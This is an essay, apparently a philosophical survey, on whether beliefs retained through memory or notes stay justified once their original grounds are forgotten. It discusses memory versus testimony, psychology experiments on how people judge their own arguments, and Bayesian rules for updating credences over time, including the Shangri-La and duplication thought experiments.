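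He tries to break the deadlock by asking why people call beliefs irrational at all. He answers that this criticism leads people to change how they form beliefs, which makes what they tell others more reliable. Evidence that their methods are unreliable does not always lead people to change them. A gambler who sees her long record of losses may conclude that her luck is about to turn, but she might still change her habits if people called her reasoning foolish.

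Dogramaci argues that criticising Joe for his present belief would achieve nothing, because Joe cannot connect it with wishful thinking that he has forgotten. If someone tells him where the belief came from, that should be enough to make him reconsider, and if he ignores it he makes a new mistake. Anyone who wants to warn others against wishful thinking can criticise what Joe did originally. Dogramaci concludes that Joe's present belief is rational.

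The argument assumes that calling someone "irrational" is correct only when doing so serves the word's purpose. Even on that assumption, criticism may do more good than Dogramaci allows. If other students refuse to accept a lemma from someone who cannot say where it came from, she is more likely to record her grounds next time. Dogramaci would instead encourage this through other kinds of advice, such as telling people to double-check their conclusions. He thinks Joe may keep his belief that coffee is healthy, but he denies that Joe knows it and thinks it appropriate to warn others not to trust Joe's word on the subject.

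### Whether the past matters more than the future

In later work, Frise argues that a belief's past affects whether it is justified no more directly than its future does. Almost nobody thinks Ruth is justified in believing the tip is $3.10 just because she is about to calculate it correctly. If her reasoning does not count before it happens, something should explain why it counts afterwards. Frise finds no good explanation and concludes that only the present directly affects whether a belief is justified.

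Causes come before their effects, so only past reasoning can have produced a present belief. This is a better explanation than the future still being open, because both meals could have taken place last year, and everything about them would then be equally settled. Frise asks why justification should follow the direction of causation.

Frise supports this doubt with a variation on the tip case. Suppose Ruth completes the calculation correctly but does not form the belief that the tip is $3.10. She now has good reason to believe it, but it is unclear how long she keeps that reason. If only the past counts, she will still have it in five years, which is absurd. If she has it only while she is disposed to recall her result, then something in the present matters, and Frise thinks this present factor could explain her justification without appeal to the past.

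That last step does not follow. To be worth something, a banknote must be intact now, but it must also have come from the mint, and a perfect forgery did not. Similarly, Ruth's justification might require both that she is disposed to recall her result and that she once calculated it well. If the disposition alone were enough, Tom would be justified too, since he shares it, and Kelly denies that he is.

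The tip case also suggests why the direction of causation might matter. Ruth's calculation made her answer depend on her bill, so if the bill had been $16.50, she would have arrived at $3.30. Before she calculated, she had no answer that could depend on the bill.

Frise can reply that this concerns a different question. He distinguishes having good reason to believe something from holding the belief on a good basis. His argument is only about having good reason, and he allows that the basis may involve the past. Ruth and Tom could then have equally good reason to believe the answer is $3.10, although only Ruth's belief comes from a sound calculation. This concedes a lot about stored conclusions, because the reasoner already holds them and wants to know how well founded they are. Frise is also willing to say that Tom is justified, since by forgetting his bill he has lost his reason to doubt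 his answer. Frise's argument shows that historical theorists need to explain why the order of events matters, but it does not refute Kelly's verdict.

### Finding a conclusion with no grounds attached

Suppose that on Friday the student finds only the statement of the lemma in her notebook. On a preservationist view, she may use it if her belief in it was justified on Monday, she has believed it ever since and she has no defeater. But she can't tell from the notebook whether she meets these conditions, so the view may permit her to use the lemma without helping her decide whether to.

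On the conservative view, if she still believes the lemma and nothing counts against it, she may keep believing it, even if it began as a guess. If she reads the line in her notebook and has no opinion about it, conservatism gives her no reason to accept it, because the principle applies only to what she already believes.

For an evidentialist, whether her belief in the lemma is justified depends on the evidence she has now. She may seem to remember proving the lemma, or she may know that unmarked lines in her notebook have usually turned out to be theorems. If she has no such evidence, she should suspend judgement until she finds some, for example by trying the lemma on a few numbers. Dogramaci would not call her irrational for keeping a belief whose origin she has forgotten, but if it began as a guess, she should not assure a classmate that she knows it.

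None of these views requires the student to rederive the lemma before she uses it. Ruth and Tom can settle the matter by checking the bill and doing a few seconds of arithmetic, but rederiving the lemma might take her an afternoon. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely the lemma is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be for her.

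## Whether your earlier self is a witness like any other

If the student found the lemma in a classmate's notebook, she would want to know how good the classmate is at proofs. Perhaps she should ask the same about herself when she finds the lemma in her own notebook or simply remembers it. Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in speech or in writing. Barnett (2015) writes in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that most philosophers who have written about both memory and testimony treat them alike. He argues that a diary is testimony from one's former self but memory is not.

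### Whether trust needs evidence

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines that you ask a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane, and you have no evidence about how trustworthy she is. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think you should suspend belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that they require positive reasons for thinking a speaker is reliable. In this way they try to reduce testimony's support to support from other sources, such as perception and memory. Non-reductionists, who follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, accept some version of Burge's Acceptance Principle, which entitles a person to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to.

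A reductionist student would not use a line in her notebook until she had evidence that her notes are reliable, which she could get by re-proving a sample of old lemmas. A non-reductionist student could use the line unless something counted against it. But she would still have to know that her Monday self had presented the lemma as true, because a bare statement might only be a guess.

Reductionism is much harder to apply to memory as a whole. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues that nobody could gather evidence about how reliable memory is without remembering how it has performed. Critics of reductionism about testimony similarly object that young children learn from adults without being able to judge who is reliable. Weatherson thinks those critics underestimate children, who are good at tracking which informants to believe. But even a reasoner who is good at judging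 reliability lacks the information to assess her memory without relying on it. So a person can consistently demand evidence before believing a stranger and still trust her own memory by default.

### The detective, the chief and the diary

In Barnett's main example, a detective examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without rethinking the clues. Whether the detective is justified seems to depend on how good the clues are. The chief doesn't know the clues, so whether he is justified depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion. When he reads in an old diary that Plum was the murderer, he is in the same position as the chief. Even if the clues are on another page of the diary, they don't support his belief until he reads them.

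On the diary model, remembering always works like this. When the student recalls the lemma, she first learns that she seems to remember it. To conclude that the lemma is true, she needs justification for thinking that her memory records her past judgements accurately and that those judgements were usually right. If her memory is accurate 98% of the time and 95% of what she judged to be proved is true, the lemma has about a 93% chance of being both accurately remembered and true, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

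Barnett finds this model in Descartes, Chisholm, Feldman and the American philosopher John Pollock. It is compatible with trusting memory by default, since a diary theorist can say that people are entitled to assume their memories are reliable. But it implies that when the detective talks to the chief, clues he could easily recall don't help justify his belief unless he actually recalls them.

### Sherlock and Clouseau

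Suppose Sherlock tells you one thing and Clouseau tells you something unrelated. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons for what he says, while Clouseau is unreliable and has none. Nothing you know favours one over the other, and you believe both. Philosophers who think a source's actual credibility matters can say that only the belief you got from Sherlock is justified. Reliabilists can point out that Sherlock is usually right, and transmissivists, who think that testimony can pass on the speaker's own justification, can point out that Clouseau has none to pass on.

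Barnett rejects both theories. He argues that if you are not justified in believing Clouseau, you must be justified in withholding belief from what Clouseau says, because you have to take some attitude to it. You could then justifiably believe Sherlock and withhold belief from Clouseau. But this would be flagrantly irrational, since you have no reason to prefer one to the other. So your two beliefs must be equally justified.

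A reliabilist could reply that justification need not match what is rational from your point of view. Barnett points out that reliabilists already make some allowance for that point of view, since they agree that strong evidence against a reliable source defeats your justification for trusting it. This makes their position look arbitrary, though it doesn't refute them, because they would forbid you to trust a source against your evidence but allow you to favour one of two sources without any evidence.

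Barnett then gives a similar case about memory. On Monday you formed one belief for good reasons, and on Tuesday you formed another for bad reasons. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without thinking about the reasons, although you haven't forgotten them. The diary model has to treat the two beliefs alike. Barnett judges that only Monday's belief is justified, and here it would not be irrational to keep Monday's belief and drop Tuesday's, because you still have Tuesday's reasons and could see that they are bad.

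Barnett argues that responsibility doesn't explain the difference, even though you are to blame for your own bad reasoning but not for Clouseau's. In Barnett's example, you read two entries in your long-lost diary, one of which you originally believed for good reasons and the other for bad ones. You have forgotten everything about them, and you read only the conclusions. You would be to blame for the bad entry, but you still couldn't reasonably believe one entry and not the other, just as with Sherlock and Clouseau.

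### What a remembered belief rests on

Barnett's explanation is that reasons justify a belief only if the person holds the belief for those reasons. The detective still believes that Plum did it when he is thinking about something else. At those times he does not seem to remember anything about the case, so a seeming memory cannot be his reason. It would be strange if his reason changed from the clues to a seeming memory as soon as he spoke to the chief. But when he finds the diary years later, he forms a new belief, and his reason for it is what is written in the diary.

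Pollock based his argument for the diary model on the limits of attention. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so by the end of a long argument they are no longer thinking about its premises. Barnett replies that a belief you are not thinking about is still a belief, and can still be your reason for holding another. On his view, the student's reason at line 8 of her proof can be line 1 itself, not the fact that she seems to remember line 1.

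Weatherson accepts Barnett's conclusion but doubts that the case of Monday's and Tuesday's beliefs supports it. He holds that as long as you still have the evidence on which you based a judgment, having made the judgment gives you no further support for it. A diary theorist can therefore say that on Wednesday you should go by Tuesday's bad reasons and ignore your memory of the verdict. The case is a problem only for someone who, like Pollock, counts nothing but present thoughts as reasons. That seems right, so the case does not refute a milder version of the diary model.

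Barnett also limits his argument to people who still have their original reasons. By Friday the student may remember the lemma but not the proof. Suppose she also remembers a second lemma, which she accepted for bad reasons that she has forgotten, and she cannot tell which lemma was better founded. Keeping only the first would be as arbitrary as believing Sherlock but not Clouseau. Barnett's argument against transmissivism therefore seems to count against preservationism too when the original reasons are forgotten. He says that applying such reasoning to forgotten evidence is less straightforward than Feldman supposed, and he expects insights from the diary model to help with these cases.

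Weatherson has an answer for some of them. He remembers that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but he did not see it happen and does not remember how he found out. He thinks this fact became part of his evidence when he learned it and has remained part of it since. The student's lemma could similarly be part of her evidence after she has forgotten the proof.

This works only for things a person once knew. Weatherson imagines a double whose web browser was hacked in 2005 and reported the wrong winner. The double can't have the reported win as evidence, because it didn't happen, so his only evidence seems to be his apparent memory. Weatherson concedes that this is not a happy result. It implies that two people who seem to remember the winner equally well can have different kinds of evidence, and neither can tell which kind he has.

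### Replies open to Burge

Burge thinks that hearing someone's words lets a belief's content pass from one mind to another, much as preservative memory carries it from one time to another. Christensen and Kornblith object with a case where Mary tells Ben there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he hallucinated Mary's remark, he loses his justification. But someone who proved Pythagoras's theorem with the help of a diagram keeps their justification even after learning that they hallucinated the diagram. Ben's belief depends on Mary having spoken, just as a belief that comes from a diary depends on what is written in it.

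One possible reply for Burge, as Barnett notes, is to deny that a belief's justification must come from the reasons for which the person holds it. A student might believe a theorem because her teacher asserted it, while her justification comes from the teacher's proof. But this separates why she believes the theorem from what makes her belief reasonable, and Burge would have to explain why it doesn't matter that she has never seen the proof.

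A more promising reply is that a speaker's reasons affect what a listener can know, but not whether her belief is reasonable. On Graham's reading, Burge's entitlement requires a person's capacity to be working normally and to be reliable in normal conditions. She can still be entitled to believe what she is told when she unknowingly meets a habitual liar or an incompetent. Burge could then say that you are entitled to believe both Sherlock and Clouseau, but that only Sherlock can give you knowledge. Barnett agrees that a speaker's bad reasons normally prevent the listener from knowing. On this reply, the word "proved" in the student's notebook would make it equally reasonable for her to use the lemma whether or not Monday's proof was sound, but an unsound proof would normally prevent her from knowing that the lemma is true.

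One can also give up the analogy between memory and testimony and keep much of the theory. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007) traces a tension in Burge's account to this analogy and revises the account to remove it. Malmgren denies that testimony can provide a priori knowledge, but she does not think her argument carries over to memory.

### A notebook in constant use

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can become part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has severe memory loss and writes down everything he needs to know. In Barnett's version, Otto learns on Monday from a trusted source that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and records both the address and the source. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address but not the source. Clark and Chalmers would say that on Tuesday he still believed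 the museum was on 53rd Street, because his notebook serves as his memory.

This seems to undermine the line Barnett draws between diaries and memory. He doubts that the notebook functions like memory, but his theory doesn't depend on that. If Otto already has the belief on Tuesday, before he looks in the notebook, his reason for it cannot be that it is written there. His reason would have to be what the trusted source told him. Barnett accepts that in this case the notebook should count as memory, so the objection moves the line but doesn't remove it.

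The student's notebook probably doesn't qualify, because she opens it only occasionally and often has no opinion about a line until she reads it. Even Otto's notebook would give him only some of the advantages of memory. If he had written down the address but not the source, he would be like someone who remembers a conclusion but not the grounds for it.

### Judging your own argument as someone else's

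Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested how critically people treat their own arguments. They recruited 237 people online, who chose answers to five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer backed by an argument, and could change their minds. The researchers had written these arguments but presented them as other participants' work. On one problem, however, they secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had not given.

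When the researchers described the switch afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument, including 66% of those whose original answer was wrong and 41% of those whose original answer was right.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer before writing their arguments. Of the 86 people in the main analysis who missed the switch, only 19 changed their answer while writing, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. When they later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness, because people seem to examine an argument properly only when it comes from someone else.

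But the switch changed two things at once. Participants thought that someone else had written the argument, and also that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues say that people examine arguments less carefully when they agree with the conclusion, so disagreement could account for much of the effect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a later experiment that presented equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. This fits the idea that disagreement matters more than authorship, but the experiment did not compare people's own arguments with those of others.

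Rejecting the argument also meant keeping the answer in the reminder, so more than half of those who missed the switch stuck with an answer they had never given. They may have trusted a false record of their earlier selves as much as they distrusted someone else. They did not reject good and bad arguments equally often, so they did weigh the arguments to some extent.

The results also leave out about half the participants. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the switched problem correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had answered it incorrectly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, suggests that some of those who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention.

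Trusting one's own conclusions by default may still be reasonable, but the experiments suggest that casually rereading an argument is a poor test of it. The student might do better to imagine that a rival wrote Monday's proof and that she herself believes the lemma is false. She might then reject a sound proof, however, since participants also rejected about four in ten of their own arguments for right answers.

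### Telling memory from testimony

Whether a stored conclusion should count as memory or testimony depends first on whether the student has believed it all along, not on whether it is in her head or on paper. If she has believed the lemma since Monday and still has the proof among her beliefs, her belief can rest on the proof, even when she isn't thinking about it. If she had forgotten the lemma and came to believe it again by reading her notebook, she is relying on testimony.

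Another test is to ask what would happen if the notebook entry turned out to be forged. A belief based on the entry would lose its support, but one she had held since Monday would not necessarily. She can also rely on the notebook for only part of a lemma, as when she remembers most of it but looks up whether it said "prime".

A reasoner who remembers a lemma but has forgotten its proof is in a position between ordinary memory and testimony. She still holds the belief, as in ordinary memory, but she can no longer use the proof to check it. She should treat the lemma much as she would treat testimony and, before using it, consider how careful she usually is and how well she remembers such things.

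As a witness, her earlier self has some advantages over a stranger. She probably had no motive to deceive herself, and she knows her own notation and habits. But she may share her earlier self's blind spots. If a classmate has proved the lemma independently, the classmate's word may be better evidence than her own note.

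## Probabilities over time and the loss of evidence

A student who has forgotten the proof of a lemma can be 80% or 99% confident in it, rather than fully trusting it or dropping it. Bayesian epistemology studies how these degrees of confidence, called credences, should fit together and how they should change. Its standard rule makes each new credence depend on an old one, which seems to give past conclusions a formal role in reasoning.

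### Yesterday's credence as today's starting point

The rule is called conditionalization. Write Cr₀(A) for a person's credence in a claim A before she learns something, Cr₁(A) for her credence afterwards, and Cr₀(A | E) for her earlier credence in A on the supposition that E is true. As Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection*, if she learns E and nothing more, then

Cr₁(A) = Cr₀(A | E) = Cr₀(A & E) / Cr₀(E).

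Suppose the student finds an unlabeled line in her notebook and thinks there is a 50% chance that she proved it and a 50% chance that she guessed it. She writes 80% of her proved results and 20% of her guesses in ink. Whether or not she uses ink, she ticks 60% of her proved results and 20% of her guesses. On Thursday she notices that the line is in ink, and on Friday that it has a tick.

Thursday: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80
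Friday: 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

Friday's calculation starts from Thursday's 0.8, a stored conclusion based partly on the ink, and does not use the ink directly. She could have forgotten the ink overnight and still reached the right answer. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell, 2025) describes this as sequential updating, in which each update starts from the credences the last one produced.

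A stored credence is not always enough to work out how to update on new evidence. If she learns on Saturday that she had no pencil that week, the ink was not evidence and her credence should fall to 0.75. Someone who had kept only the 0.92 could not work this out. An ideal Bayesian can, because she also keeps a credence conditional on every such supposition, but no real notebook or brain could hold them all.

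### Deferring to a future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person also defers to the credences she will have later:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

If the student thinks her credence in A tomorrow is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, her credence today should be 70%. Van Fraassen called this principle Reflection and defended it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone who considers each bet fair when she takes it.

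Suppose the student thinks there is an even chance that her credence in A will be exactly 50% on Friday, and that A is 90% likely if it is. Today she pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, with a refund if her Friday credence is not 50%. She also bets 20 cents at even odds that it will be 50%. If it is, she sells a $1 ticket on A on Friday for 50 cents. The two tickets cancel out and leave her 40 cents down, and she wins 20 cents on the side bet. If her Friday credence is not 50%, she gets her refund but loses the side bet, so she loses 20 cents either way. Briggs shows that nearly the same bets guarantee a loss for someone who violates conditionalization.

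But Reflection is a bad rule for anyone who expects to forget or become impaired. William Talbott imagined a person eating spaghetti who knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti 10% of the time. Reflection requires her to be only 10% confident that she is eating spaghetti now. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires someone who is certain she will take it to be 99% confident already that she will be able to fly. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair him. He offered a more general treatment of Reflection that did not rely on Dutch books.

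A bookmaker could still profit from the spaghetti eater. She would pay 99 cents tonight for a ticket worth $1 if she is eating spaghetti tonight, and later sell it for 10 cents, although each trade is reasonable when she makes it. Christensen concluded that losing on bets made at different times does not show that someone is irrational, because a person who changes her mind is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since people could not reason or plan if their earlier and later selves were no more consistent with each other than strangers are.

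Briggs instead restricts Reflection to a person who is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true. Given any discovery that would take her to credence *r* in A tomorrow, her present conditional credence in A is then already *r*, so the average over all such discoveries is also *r*. The spaghetti eater does not meet the condition about updating, because she expects to forget.

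Few people can be certain that either condition holds, so Briggs adds a correction. Supposing that her later credence will be *r*, a person should now have credence *r* − *D*, where *D* is the amount by which she expects *r* to exceed the credence her evidence will support. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, a magician named Persi is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed and will otherwise guess. He is so persuasive that his listener will be certain of whatever he tells her. If he reports heads, he is 95% likely to be right, so *D* is 5 percentage points. Supposing that she will be certain of heads, the listener should therefore now be 95% confident of it.

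Briggs argues that the bets against someone who violates conditionalization reveal incoherence, while the bets against someone who violates Reflection reveal only self-doubt, meaning that she suspects her own beliefs are incoherent. That suspicion can be well founded, so the guaranteed loss does not show that the spaghetti eater should change her mind about her dinner.

### Deferring to an earlier self

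Talbott's case can also run backwards. Years later, the diner finds a diary entry recording that she was 99% confident she was eating spaghetti. Apart from that, she knows only that she has it 10% of the time. She should now be 99% confident, because her earlier self could see the plate. The rule she follows is

Cr₁(A | Cr₀(A) = r) = r,

provided that she is certain of three things. Her earlier self reached *r* by conditionalizing on true evidence. She started from initial credences that the diner still accepts. Her evidence also included everything relevant that the diner has now. Under these conditions the averaging argument for Briggs's restricted principle works in this direction too. If the diner has since learned something relevant, such as that the restaurant ran out of spaghetti that night, she should ask what her earlier self would have thought given that news. If she suspects that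 she used to be overconfident, she should subtract the expected error, as with Persi.

Christopher Meacham stated a more general version in 2010. As Cassell presents it, a person who learns E should set

Cr₁(A) = Σᵢ Cr₁(my previous credences were pᵢ) × pᵢ(A | E).

Each pᵢ is a complete set of credences that she might have had. She works out the credence in A given E under each set, and weights the results by how likely she thinks it is that the set was hers. If E has no bearing on A, this gives her best estimate of her earlier credence in A. Meacham offered the formula to Bayesians who think that only present states matter, but did not endorse that view himself. Brian Hedden, who does endorse it, thinks people should defer to anyone they take to be an expert, which could include an earlier self with more evidence.

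Cassell objects that people often have no opinion about their earlier credences, and Meacham's formula gives no result in those cases. A person may also be wrongly certain that she used to have some credence, and she will then defer to a credence she never had. The diary reduces both risks for the diner, but someone who just finds herself believing something has no such record.

### The road to Shangri-La

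Frank Arntzenius's best-known case, published in 2003 and quoted in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, concerns a traveller to Shangri-La. By law, travellers may enter only if, once inside, they no longer know which path they took. The guardians toss a fair coin to decide his path, which is by the mountains on heads and by the sea on tails. If he goes by the sea, they replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If he goes by the mountains, they leave his memory alone, so he loses nothing. He knows all of this in advance.

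Weatherson calls the traveller Hugh and supposes that the coin landed heads. Before the toss, Hugh's credence in heads is 0.5. On the path he sees mountains, which he could see only if the coin landed heads, so his credence rises to 1. Inside the gate he has vivid memories of mountains, but he would have had them either way. If they are all he has to go on, his credence in heads is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

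Arntzenius accepts this result. He compares Hugh with a companion who never looked out of the window, and who should obviously be 50% confident on arrival. It would be odd if Hugh were in a better position, since he can no longer tell whether he really saw what he seems to remember.

Yet nobody has touched Hugh's memory, and nothing unexpected has happened. Conditionalization could not have produced the drop, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Hugh also violates Reflection while still on the path, since he is certain of heads but expects soon to be only 50% confident of it.

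Meacham's formula does not determine Hugh's credence in heads. Hugh was certain of heads if he came by the mountains and certain of tails if he came by the sea. The formula therefore requires his credence in heads to equal his credence that he used to be certain of heads. He knows that these two claims are either both true or both false, so any number from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. To arrive at 0.5, he must already have decided that his apparent memories are no evidence of what he used to think. A note he had written while on the path would restore his certainty if the guardians could not forge or alter it.

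Schwarz supposes in *Shangri La Variations* that Hugh, while on the mountain path, can choose how his beliefs will change at the gate. If he wants them to be as accurate as possible, he should plan to stay confident. His error, measured as the squared distance from the truth, will then be 0, whereas dropping to 0.5 would give an error of 0.25.

A plan made before the coin toss must also cover the sea route, and which plan is best depends on what the guardians do. The follow-up post *What if I went by the Sea?* considers a reading on which they replace only Hugh's evidence about the journey. He could then keep his earlier credence on either route and be right both times. But if they put a sea traveller into the same state of mind he would have had after a mountain journey, he will end up with the same credence in heads on both routes. His expected error is then 0.5 if he plans to be certain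 he came by the mountains, and 0.25 if he plans to be 50% confident.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) reaches a similar answer about a treasure hidden in one of three chests. An experimenter opens the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, he puts you that night into whatever state you would have been in had the chest been empty. Schwarz thinks you should end up giving each chest a probability of one third, even if both opened chests were empty and the experimenter never tampered with you. Since your final beliefs cannot depend on what you saw, you should plan as if you were going to see nothing. By the same reasoning, Hugh should be 50% confident if the guardians would have copied his whole state of mind, but he can stay certain if they would have changed only his apparent memories.

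### When a possible error becomes a reason for doubt

Weatherson agrees that Hugh has a reason to distrust his memory, but thinks such reasons are rare. In Weatherson's view, memory keeps a fact in a person's evidence only if she receives no significant evidence against it and has no good reason to doubt her ability to preserve it. Hugh doesn't meet the second condition because the guardians have told him how close he came to having false memories.

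In Weatherson's variation, visitors must first choose between two yeast spreads, Vegemite and Marmite. Sati, who has always preferred Vegemite, chooses it and goes by the mountains. The guardians toss a coin only for people who choose Marmite. Anyone who loses the toss goes by the sea, and the guardians give him false memories of the mountains and of a lifelong preference for Vegemite. Joe chooses Marmite and loses the toss. On arrival, Sati and Joe learn how the system works, and both feel relieved, believing they chose Vegemite.

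Weatherson judges that Sati knows she came by the mountains and that Joe shouldn't be very confident that he did. If their evidence consisted only of how things now seem to them, they would have the same evidence. So Sati's evidence must include what she learned on the way. She knows that she would have had faulty memories if she had liked Marmite and lost the toss, but that is a reason for doubt only if she has some reason to think that she liked Marmite.

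Joe could say all of this with equal conviction. If half of all visitors choose Marmite, a quarter of all visitors end up like Joe, and only two thirds of those who remember choosing Vegemite did so. Someone who wanted a policy for all visitors with these memories would recommend a credence of about 67% that they chose Vegemite. Weatherson rejects this framing because it asks how probable Sati's past is while leaving out her knowledge of it. On his theory, Sati knows more than Joe, although neither can tell which position they are in, as with Weatherson and his misinformed double.

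He also admits that it remains puzzling why doubts about memory should take evidence away if memory only preserves evidence and does not supply it. He thinks Hugh's case shows that they can, but he does not explain why.

### Whether the past can bind the present

Time-slice theorists draw the more general lesson from such cases that an earlier credence matters only if the reasoner now has evidence about it. Hedden argues that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental states. Sarah Moss, who named time-slice epistemology, says that Hugh can no longer be sure of his route because he can no longer trust his apparent memory.

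Hedden also appeals to a puzzle about personal identity, which Cassell quotes. A machine in New York scans and destroys a traveller called Pre, then creates exact duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. We can say what Lefty should believe when she gets new evidence without settling that question. But conditionalization, as a rule for one person over time, would apply to Lefty only if she is Pre.

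Schwarz replies that the rule need not mention personal identity. It applies whenever one state of belief develops out of another, whether or not the same person has both. Hedden had already objected that any such continuity would be arbitrary and would come in degrees. Differences of degree make some cases unclear, but the student's beliefs on Friday plainly develop out of those she had on Monday.

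Another argument concerns a person who learns what she used to think and what two equally well-informed colleagues used to think. It seems arbitrary for her to favour her own earlier credence by starting from it. Schwarz answers that conditionalization governs how her beliefs change as evidence comes in, not how she should choose among three sets of credences. Her earlier credence matters because the change starts from it, even if she does not know what it was.

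This is a good defence of conditionalization as a standard for a reasoning process, but it does not help someone whose reasoning has been interrupted. When the student finds her old credence in her notebook beside those of two classmates, she does face a choice, and she should weigh the three by how much evidence each person had and how well each used it.

Schwarz's best argument against time-slice theory is an example in which you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, and to reach that answer you must carry over what you saw a moment earlier. A time-slice theorist can say that what you should believe depends on whether you remember the two apples, and that forgetting them would be unfortunate but not irrational. Schwarz thinks that an ideally rational person would not forget, although people with limited minds can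 sensibly discard information. He also imagines a creature made by stitching together one-second segments of different rational people. Each segment is coherent, but nobody would call the whole a rational agent. Jennifer Carr, who also defends norms that hold across time, raised related concerns about time-slice epistemology in 2015.

Time-slice theorists want to explain why conditionalization usually works without giving a person's past credences authority over her present ones. Hedden assumes that there is one ideally rational set of initial credences, *p*, and replaces conditionalization with the rule that a person's credence in A should always be *p*(A | E), where E is all the evidence she has at the time. If she loses no evidence, this gives the same results as conditionalization. If she forgets the ink, however, her credence should be what the remaining evidence supports, and her old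 credence of 0.8 counts only if she has evidence that she once held it.

Cassell objects that a person may remember having had evidence for a claim while present appearances suggest it is false. If both count as evidence, her evidence is contradictory and Hedden's formula gives no answer. One could respond that her evidence is only that things seemed one way then and seem another way now, which is consistent. This response has a real but modest drawback. As Cassell replies, it ties the formula to one theory of evidence, when Hedden wanted it to work with any.

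Cassell's own rule keeps Hedden's *p* and weights each piece of conflicting evidence by how confident the person now is that its source was the more reliable one. Suppose she remembers seeing a blue bird, but the bird does not look blue now. If she is 75% confident that her earlier look was more reliable, she gives "blue" a weight of 0.75 and "not blue" a weight of 0.25, and averages what *p* recommends in each case. As Cassell acknowledges, these weights do not reflect how much more reliable one source was than the other. The rule also requires her to remember what she saw, so if she has kept only a conclusion and forgotten its grounds, she has no old evidence to weigh.

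### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Schwarz goes further than the defenders of memory and argues that a belief should sometimes survive even when all of one's present evidence has stopped supporting it. Roughly, his principle is

Cr₁(A) = Cr₀(A),

provided that A cannot change from true to false or back, and that supposing she was about to learn what she then learned would not have changed her earlier credence in A. Unlike the rule the diner used, this does not require her to know what her earlier credence was.

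Suppose you start building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat on Monday and switch it on on Friday. The duplicate then has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If these are your only evidence, and you treat the two positions as equally likely, you should be only 50% confident that you are not the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay as confident as you were on Monday, since you knew all along that the duplicate would exist and never took that as a reason for doubt.

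If you do become unsure, you can predict that your beliefs will become less accurate. A bookmaker can also exploit you in a version where you duplicate your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you are only 50% confident that you did, so you sell it back for 60 cents and lose 30 cents. You could even calm your fear about a lump in your neck by having someone make 100 copies of you, all with harmless lumps, because you would then become confident that yours was harmless.

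A critic may answer that you have lost information, and that people who lose information often lose accuracy and money. Schwarz replies that you need not lose it, since you could keep your belief. However, he admits that his argument depends on the duplicate not being a continuation of you, which is not obvious. If both people count as continuations of you, a policy of staying confident makes one of them right and the other badly wrong, and a credence of 50% gives a smaller total squared error.

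In another of Schwarz's cases, you keep all your evidence. A coin is 99% likely to land heads. While you and your friend Pedro sleep, an experimenter tosses it. On heads, he splits Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you whole. On tails, he splits you into 99 copies and leaves Pedro whole. Each of the 100 people then wakes in a separate room. You wake and notice that you are not Pedro. After heads, only 1 of the 100 rooms contains someone who is not Pedro, and after tails, 99 do. If you are equally likely to be in any room, heads and tails are now equally likely, because 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. Schwarz thinks you should still be 99% confident of heads, since you knew that you would wake up and not be Pedro.

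How persuasive this is depends on how you count the copies. A credence of 99% minimises your successors' expected average error, but 50% minimises their expected total error, because tails would produce 99 people making the same mistake. Schwarz acknowledges a similar difficulty in counting your winnings after tails. He also grants that most of his cases are far-fetched, and that fitting beliefs to present evidence may work well in ordinary life.

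### The reasoner who never needs a proof

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every necessary truth. The student's lemma is a necessary truth, so an ideal Bayesian is certain of it before writing the first line of the proof. She also sees at once everything that follows from what she accepts, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The notebook example avoided this difficulty because it concerned the probability that the student had once proved a line, which is a fact about her past. An ideal Bayesian's credence that the line was true would have been 0 or 1 from the start.

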